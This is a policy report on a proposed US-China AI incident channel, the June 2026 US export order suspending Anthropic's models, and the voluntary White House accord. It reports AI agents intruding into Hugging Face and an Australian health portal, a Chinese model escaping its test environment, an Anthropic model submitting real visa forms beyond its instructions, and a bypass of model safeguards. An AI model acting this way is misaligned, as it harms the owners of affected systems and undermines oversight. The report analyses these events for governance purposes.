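In July, some 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Both companies are based in the United States, so under Bessent's latest description, the case for telling Beijing would depend on whether the break-in was "serious" enough. Chinese developers had an interest in knowing. According to the Trivium China Podcast, about 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, which are adapted from existing models, are now based on Chinese ones. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the incident. That may be right, but it doesn't settle whether US officials should tell Beijing.

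OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. They entered in June, nobody noticed until August, and the first report came on 10 September, at least 72 days after entry and at least ten days after discovery. A reporting deadline could not have shortened the time before discovery, because such deadlines usually start when someone discovers the incident.

The same intrusion would have been far more dangerous in China. Chinese officials would have found an American company's software inside a government health database weeks after it got in, and Washington would not have told them about it. They could reasonably have suspected espionage. A call from Washington in August would have helped, but officials there could have made it only if OpenAI had told them about the intrusion. Federal law would not have required OpenAI to do so, and California law probably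 wouldn't have either.

The third case involved a Chinese model, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which left its test environment during testing in Britain. People in Britain were the first in a position to notice, so Moonshot and the Chinese government may have had nothing to report until someone there told them. Britain is not part of the channel and would be more likely to tell Washington than Beijing. American officials could then know more about a Chinese model's behaviour than Chinese officials did, and a channel in which each side reports on its own models has no procedure for that. Moonshot may also be reluctant to send its records to American agencies, which accused it and five other companies of distillation in September.

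In all three cases, the developer's government was poorly placed to give the first warning. The channel would have been more useful for asking questions. A government that finds foreign AI agents in its systems could ask the other government whether it knows about them and what it is doing to stop them.

### What silence would mean

If neither government uses the channel for a year, there may have been no serious incident, or a company may have missed one, or a government may have hidden one. The other side can't tell which, so it can infer little from the silence unless serious incidents usually lead to a warning.

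This can be put in numbers. Let r be the probability that a serious incident happens in a given year, and w the probability that such an incident leads to a warning. If no warning comes, the probability that an incident happened anyway is:

r(1 − w) / (1 − rw)

Suppose the probability of an incident in a given year, r, is 0.5. If reporting an incident takes five steps that each work seven times in ten, the probability that it gets reported, w, is 0.17, and a year without a report only lowers the probability of an incident from 50 to about 45 per cent. If w is 0.59, it falls to 29 per cent. A government that later learns of an unreported incident also can't easily tell whether its rival lied or didn't know.

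Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks the Chinese government takes AI risk seriously. But based on its handling of COVID-19, she expects it to withhold information after a major security incident. The United States also has secrets to protect, and Trump has shown no wish to share them, so Washington might not volunteer much about an accident at a leading American laboratory either.

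Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues for starting with a limited channel anyway. He told The Straits Times that the two governments would need only to acknowledge that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. Named contacts, an agreed scale for grading incidents and emergency procedures could help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore agrees that such a mechanism is easily achievable but questions whether the two sides would use it effectively.

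Schaefer and Sun may both be right, because they have different incidents in mind. If a model causes an accident inside a Chinese laboratory, Beijing can hope that nobody abroad will find out, and it would gain little from issuing an embarrassing warning. If Chinese AI agents accidentally get into an American power company's network, the Americans will probably find out anyway, and they could mistake the accident for an attack if Beijing says nothing. Both governments then gain from a quick explanation, even if neither trusts the other. A thin channel could build a track record in such cases, since each side could check what it was told against what it found on its own systems.

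Regular contact would make silence a little more informative. The two governments could exchange a message every month, even if only to confirm that there was nothing to report. An official who wanted to conceal an incident would then have to sign a false statement, which the other side might later expose, instead of just saying nothing. Some would still sign, but lying would be riskier for them than staying silent is now.

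### The Cold War hotline and the health regulations

The best-known crisis line linked Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct teletype link the following year. They chose text over speech because written messages left less room for misunderstanding. Operators sent test messages every hour to check that the link worked, but the agreement did not oblige either leader to use it.

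The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carrier aircraft took off to help. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why. Soviet forces in the area could see the aircraft moving, but their government needed to know the reason. Similarly, the victim of an AI intrusion may have already detected it but still need to know the reason for it. But Johnson knew about his own planes, whereas a president may know nothing about a company's AI agents. A hotline between leaders does not help to inform him.

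The International Health Regulations, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, cover the earlier steps. Each country must keep a contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour. A government has 48 hours to assess a possible emergency and, if the event meets the criteria, 24 hours to notify the WHO. For most events, the government must notify the WHO if it answers yes to at least two of four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Officials could adapt these questions to AI fairly easily by asking, for example, whether an agent had acted outside its instructions and whether it had reached systems in another country.

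The regulations also cover a case like Kimi K3's. A government that finds evidence of a health risk outside its own territory that could spread internationally must tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. If a country has not reported a risk itself, the WHO can still act on unofficial reports and ask that country's government to confirm them.

COVID-19 tested these rules at the end of 2019, when the WHO's office in China found a public notice from Wuhan's health authorities about pneumonia cases. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January, though the regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. Meanwhile, local officials reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues about the disease. The episode supports Schaefer's prediction, but it also supports having someone who can ask questions, because the government did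 answer the WHO's request.

A country can also suffer for reporting promptly. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant and the government announced it at once. Within days, many countries, including the United States, had restricted travel from southern Africa. An AI company or government that expects a warning to bring new sanctions will have a similar reason not to report. The United States and China could reduce that fear by agreeing not to treat a prompt warning as an admission of guilt, but they have no equivalent of the WHO to receive reports of AI incidents or follow up on missing ones.

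### A standing dialogue on incidents

The fullest proposal for filling in the agreement's details comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent body that would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The two governments would introduce this structure in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

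Including industry would address a gap that Harjani and others see in the current plan, since the companies hold most of the evidence. A review after each incident would also let the two sides compare accounts. But it would not give either side access to the other's records, and each government would still have to require its own companies to report incidents.

Godek and Elmgren take their model from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. These talks, which included the Shanghai meeting in November, have lasted 28 years, but with interruptions. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled a round in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit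 to Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until April 2024. The AI dialogue could be even easier to interrupt, because it is being prepared through the trade negotiations, and the current trade truce expires in January 2027.

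## The US order that took Anthropic's models offline

A government can keep a promise about AI only if it can make its companies obey. No federal law requires American developers to report incidents, but in June 2026 the US government showed that it had a great deal of power over whether they could release a model. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, and within hours none of the company's customers could use them.

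### From release to recall and back

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping the company test Fable's safeguards before the release.

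Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company, "until further notice", from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The letter gave no reason, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

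Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that customers registered with little more than an email address, and that anyone can disguise their location with cheap software. An American could also have passed the model's answers to a foreigner without breaking the letter's terms.

The government did not publish its reasons for the order, which came after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported finding a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The Washington Examiner, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* that Amazon's chief executive told officials including Bessent about the finding, and that a series of White House meetings followed on the day of the order.

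The two sides disagree about what happened next and how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he compared the danger to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic called the finding narrow and added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match the results. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check.

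On 26 June a second government letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working on standards for security assessments. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISSI, then still called CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

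Fable came back on 1 July, after 19 days, but Mythos did not return to all its former users. A week later, only some trusted American organisations had Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The formal controls had ended, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over who should get it next.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had accepted a restriction without an order. On 26 June it released its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested the limited release, that it expected a wider release within weeks, and that it did not want the process to become the long-term default. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer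 by customer. No American company had launched a frontier model that way before.

### How export law reaches users inside the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive civilian technology abroad. The department's regulations also treat some transfers inside the United States as exports. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its office, that can count as an export to Canada. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to US permanent residents.

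The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, without the public notice and comment normally required for a new regulation. It had regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds that the method is familiar but the breadth of this letter is unprecedented.

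Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second power could justify a ban on Chinese users, but the letter applied equally to foreigners with no link to such countries. The law firm Mayer Brown says in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that there is no precedent for extending these grounds to every foreigner.

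A bigger legal difficulty is whether using a closed model counts as an export, since the customer never receives the parameters. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

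The department could reply that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because distillation lets a rival copy much of what the model can do. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this. The regulations don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer its source code. By the same reasoning, the risk of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a deemed export.

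No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel it, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Rozenshtein thinks the government's theory is plausible on its face. Anthropic protested but obeyed within hours. The next company to receive such a letter may obey too, but it would have a respectable case against the order.

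Even if the courts accept the theory, the power covers transferring a model, not training it. A developer that trains a model in its own data centre, with American staff, and keeps it there has exported nothing. It doesn't need a licence, so it has no reason to tell anyone what it has built. But a foreign engineer who handles the parameters may need a licence. Enforcing that rule could slow a laboratory down badly, but it wouldn't show officials how large a training run was or what the model could do.

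Officials can use a licence as leverage to get some information. In the June talks, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and quick warnings when someone finds a serious way around its safeguards. But these are a company's promises, and they mostly concern models close to release. An agreement with China to limit training, or to restrict how companies use a model internally, would need some other legal basis.

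### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and to select those partners together with officials.

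An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had put off signing a previous version because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

The arrangement has gaps as a basis for an agreement with Beijing. The process measures only hacking ability, so a model would not qualify for being able to help design a pathogen. Because the benchmark is classified, Chinese officials can't see where the threshold lies or whether the agency has moved it. Developers can also decline to take part.

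The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement, but it did not strictly contradict the order, because that provision limits only what the section authorises and Lutnick relied on an act of Congress. Still, anyone in Beijing who relied on the order on 2 June to predict American policy would have been wrong by 12 June.

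### Precaution or punishment

The best defence of the letter is that waiting was too risky. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer at Centre Law Group calls a fast and sweeping suspension the conservative choice, because the government can prevent the possible leak first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. If a foreign intelligence service used a model to find a weakness in a power grid, it would still know about the weakness after the model went offline. If the bypass was as serious as Sacks said, losing Fable for a few weeks did little harm by comparison.

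Many people who want more AI regulation disliked the letter as much as those who want less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for regulation, said that officials should not take such decisions impulsively or out of political favouritism, according to Japan Today. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that a functioning administration would have asked for more tests or safeguards before the release. If Anthropic's account is right, the government had taken part in testing before the release, so the June episode shows that giving officials early access to a model doesn't guarantee they will raise objections before it is released. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that Congress has written into law.

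The suspicion of favouritism had some basis. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company objected to its models being used for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's measures in August. Her ruling did not concern the Commerce Department's letter, and a narrower case about the label is still before an appeals court.

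Two weeks after the letter, officials were also restricting OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, which counts against the idea that they only wanted to hurt Anthropic. They made a request to OpenAI before release, but recalled Anthropic's models three days after release. That difference could reflect a grudge, but it could also mean that officials had learned from the first attempt.

In *State control*, Dan Wang and Julian Gewirtz compare the order to China's treatment of Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba. After Ma criticised Chinese regulators in 2020, the authorities cancelled the public share offering of his financial company, Ant Group. Wang and Gewirtz argue that both governments are struggling to decide whether their AI companies are national champions or threats to national security. The comparison challenges the expectation that American regulation will be light and predictable.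 China checks models before release, but it had never publicly recalled a leading model from one of its own companies in this way.

### What Beijing could learn from it

The back-and-forth in Washington seems to have strengthened Chinese regulators' belief that governments must keep tight control of powerful AI to prevent its misuse in cyberwarfare and bioweapons development, according to Huang and Li's *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* in the Wall Street Journal. They also reported that officials were already discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models. Trivium China wrote in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) that Beijing, having seen Washington control access to models, "wants a similar function". Both accounts rest on anonymous sources or inference, and neither suggests that anyone in Beijing became more willing to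 trust American promises.

The episode gave Beijing one reason for confidence in a US pledge to keep a certain kind of model off the market. US officials had taken a product with hundreds of millions of users offline in an evening, without a new law. If an American company released a prohibited model anyway, officials could no longer say that they had no means of stopping it, and a failure to act would look deliberate. This applies mainly to closed models, because nobody can recall published weights, and the export regulations exempt software that has already spread widely.

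The order also hurt the standing of American AI abroad, and accepting that damage might make it a costly signal that the US government was worried. Axios warned that foreign governments and companies would conclude that they shouldn't rely on American AI. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) adds that Washington will find it harder to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones could become unavailable overnight.

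But the letter was aimed at foreigners' access. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans would have kept both models, and a Chinese official would have seen the United States keeping a powerful hacking tool for itself. Some in Beijing already see Mythos in much this way. The Straits Times reports that two people familiar with official discussions told Reuters the Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use it against China. The harm to Anthropic is also a weaker signal if US officials already disliked the company, since they would have minded that harm less.

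The quick reversal is hard to interpret from outside, because a sensible regulator would lift a restriction once a company had fixed the fault, but a government that had overreacted or wanted concessions might also lift it and cite the fix. Chinese officials could read about Anthropic's new filter, but they had no published standard for judging whether it was good enough, so they couldn't tell which had happened. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration, a phrase people don't usually use for the end of a safety review.

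### Is this licensing?

MacCarthy argues that the United States has set up a "de-facto licensing regime", in which officials use export controls to decide which models the public can use, which only approved users can use, and which are banned. Dean Ball, another former Trump adviser on AI, also spoke of de facto licensing, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. Much of what happened in June fits that description. The first letter required a licence, the second exempted chosen partners, and OpenAI held Sol back when officials asked.

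Washington had something closer to a veto than a "regime", though, and officials could use it, or merely mention it, when a particular model alarmed them. A company that wants a bank licence knows that it has to apply, which office will decide, and roughly what that office will look for. American AI developers knew none of this in June. The technology analyst Kevin Xu, asked by ChinaTalk about permission to release a model, said he had no idea whom in the government a developer should call. The letter also covered only two models from one company, and the Commerce Department had withdrawn its controls two weeks before MacCarthy's article appeared.

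A foreign government can learn much more from a licensing regime than from a veto. If every frontier model needed approval under published criteria, Chinese experts could test the approved models and judge whether American officials were applying their own rules. Under a veto, a model's release may mean either that officials examined it and were satisfied or that they never examined it.

Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could publish technical thresholds in a provisional category of its export control list, so all developers would know what worries the government. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards. A bill introduced in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government an explicit power to shut models down, though the government acted without one in June.

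To decide how far to rely on an American promise, Chinese officials have to estimate both whether Washington could stop a company that broke it and whether it would choose to. Suppose, using invented figures, that Washington could stop the company 90 per cent of the time, but would choose to only 30 per cent of the time when doing so would reduce the US lead. Beijing should then expect enforcement in 27 per cent of such cases. A new law that guaranteed Washington could stop the company would raise this to just 30 per cent, while doubling Washington's willingness would raise it to 54 per cent. The June order is good evidence that Washington has the power, but it provides very little evidence of willingness, because its purpose was to keep a model away from foreigners and Washington has yet to restrain an American company for the sake of an agreement with China.

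## The voluntary White House accord with AI companies

The June order showed that officials could take a finished model away from its users. But much of what worries safety researchers happens earlier, while a company trains and tests a model on its own computers. At that stage, the government depends mostly on what companies agree to do. On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a one-page pledge on the subject, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

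IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the company signatories as Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's founder Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies build their own models and run data centres that some signatories use.

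### What the companies signed

The accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

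Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* carries a critique by someone who negotiated agreements with companies for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The critic thinks the accord leaves all of that work to others, and also objects to its wording. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, so nobody could prove that one had broken its word. This is a little too harsh, because the companies also call themselves "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. However, a company could keep that promise while choosing its own auditor and writing its own standard.

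A foreign government would find little in the text to rely on. Audit findings go to the company's own board, and the companies did not promise to share them with the government or the public. Nor did they settle what an auditor may see or whether the audit must be finished before a model's release. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary critical of the companies, adds that there are no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

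The September text had no deadlines, but the companies have since accepted some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January too. If the companies name their auditors, anyone will be able to check whether they met the first deadline.

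Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* finds that the accord's four layers add little to what leading developers had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Because the accord mostly repeats existing promises, agreeing to it is not a costly signal.

The companies' promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards may matter more. Amodei wants developers to pace their work together, but has said that this could breach antitrust law unless the government grants a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. A deal with China that relied on American companies to hold back voluntarily would raise the same antitrust problem. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord might serve as the waiver Amodei wants, but careful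 company lawyers would probably want firmer protection than a one-page pledge.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its stated task is to keep the United States in the lead, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first formal meeting discussed no new laws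 or rules.

By then the Force had dealt with its first case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

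The Force's leaders responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and that they would not tolerate late notification. But the Force has no legal power of its own to demand a report or fine a company that withholds one. Its leaders do have some powers through their ordinary jobs. In October Ferguson's agency, the FTC, sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. The FTC was looking for violations of consumer protection law, mainly whether the companies had misled or harmed customers, and a company can train a dangerous model while being honest with its customers.

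Michael is designing a process for companies to report incidents and was still working on the standards in mid-November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them.

On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a definition that the incident channel with China could borrow. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or security measures, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also define near-misses. The visa applications would probably qualify, although they killed nobody and cost very little. The agencies don't count an agent hijacked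 by a hacker, because it is following someone's instructions, but Bessent wants the channel to cover hackers too.

### What the government can test

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the part of the government best equipped to check a company's claims. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, its $15 million a year is about a sixth of what Britain's AI Security Institute gets, and consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Britain has no major AI developer, yet its government promised the institute another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

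The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an adequate American centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run. A House bill would write CAISSI into law and give it $20 million, less than a third of the lower figure. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

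More money would let CAISI test more models, but it would still need the companies' consent to see them before release. In 2024, when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). It later made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation.

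Trump's June order added a second voluntary route, under which companies can give the government up to 30 days' early access to models that are especially good at hacking. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not release the document, the tests or a start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. A Chinese official therefore can't tell which unreleased American models the government has tested, or whether a company refused testing.

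CAISSI can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, but in June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), partly because the reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Ending publication would also deprive Chinese officials of results they could have compared with their own.

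American officials don't have to act on what CAISSI finds. According to Transformer, CAISSI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the June order, but the results had little influence on the decision. The British institute also lacks regulatory powers and depends on voluntary agreements, though in Transformer's view it has more influence within its own government. In the autumn the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. A British minister later said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Washington is very unlikely to let Chinese officials test American models if it hesitates to let one of its closest allies do so.

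### What Washington could promise Beijing

American officials can reliably promise China only what the companies volunteer. If they promised to tell China whenever an American model escaped from its test environment, a single company that kept quiet could make them break the promise without knowing it.

This is more a choice than a fixed limit of American law. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. Trump cancelled Biden's order within hours of returning to office (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). The FTC's demands show that officials can still compel a company to hand over records, but officials need some reason to ask. They also have to keep most of what they receive confidential, so the records would do little to reassure Beijing.

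Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see American policy as an attempt to redefine the government's relationship with frontier AI companies. Chinese officials who share this view may be slower to believe that Washington didn't know about an incident.

American companies publish more about safety than most Chinese ones, and outsiders have several ways to expose their failures. Independent researchers found some of the 2026 incidents first. Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI for alleged breaches of consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Such lawsuits can make internal documents public. Journalists revealed in 2024 that OpenAI had threatened to take departing staff's shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI dropped the terms. California now protects AI workers who report catastrophic risks.

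China benefits from all this without inspecting anyone. In the compliance condition, the chance of catching a breach of an American promise, p, is higher than the weak reporting rules would suggest. But these methods are weakest when a model misbehaves inside its developer's own network, where there is no outside victim to complain, and a lawsuit may take years to reveal what happened.

### Two accounts from the companies

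In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's own claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

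An outsider can judge the reasoning that METR published and confirm that METR criticised Anthropic in public, which is some evidence of independence. But examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A Chinese expert who read only the published material would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could not have discovered why. METR's agreement may also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic can't rely on its models' limitations once it has trained more capable models.

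AI Central reports that the FTC plans to compel testimony from METR, which audited several of the year's incidents. Its testimony could reveal facts the companies withheld, but companies may also show their auditors less if they expect the government to question those auditors.

OpenAI's account of its pause is harder to check. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company reported that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it says a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The admission that a model got onto the internet is fairly believable because it embarrasses the company, but the pause makes OpenAI look good, so a sceptic would want more evidence for it.

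An outsider could confirm that OpenAI published this account and that its customers could still use its products, but neither fact would show whether the company had stopped training. The same computers can train a model or answer customers' questions, so even power-meter readings might not show whether training had stopped. Many employees would presumably know if the company had invented the pause, and one of them might reveal it, but a government relying on an 11-day pause would need to find out before the pause ended.

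The 35-second claim would be easier to test. An auditor could order a halt at a time it chose and measure how long the output took to stop. It would not need to see the model's parameters or training methods. One successful test would not prove that the system covered every computer, but repeated tests on jobs the auditor picked at random would make a false claim risky. OpenAI could let its new external auditor run these tests under the accord and publish the results without revealing much.

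### How long an American promise lasts

Any of these arrangements could also end after a change of policy in Washington. How easily depends on the legal form.

| Form of promise | Who has to agree to it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | The company |
| Executive order | The president | Any president, at once |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | A later statute, though a president may not enforce the first |
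| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president alone |

The accord's signatories suggested that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. AI Central suspects that this would suit them, because they already have most of the required staff and procedures, while smaller competitors would have to pay for new ones. Even if so, China would have more reason to rely on a law than on a voluntary accord, because companies could not drop the law when a competitor pulled ahead.

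Two reporting bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, have stalled in Congress and will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control that month. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, but Trump would have to sign it, or supporters would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

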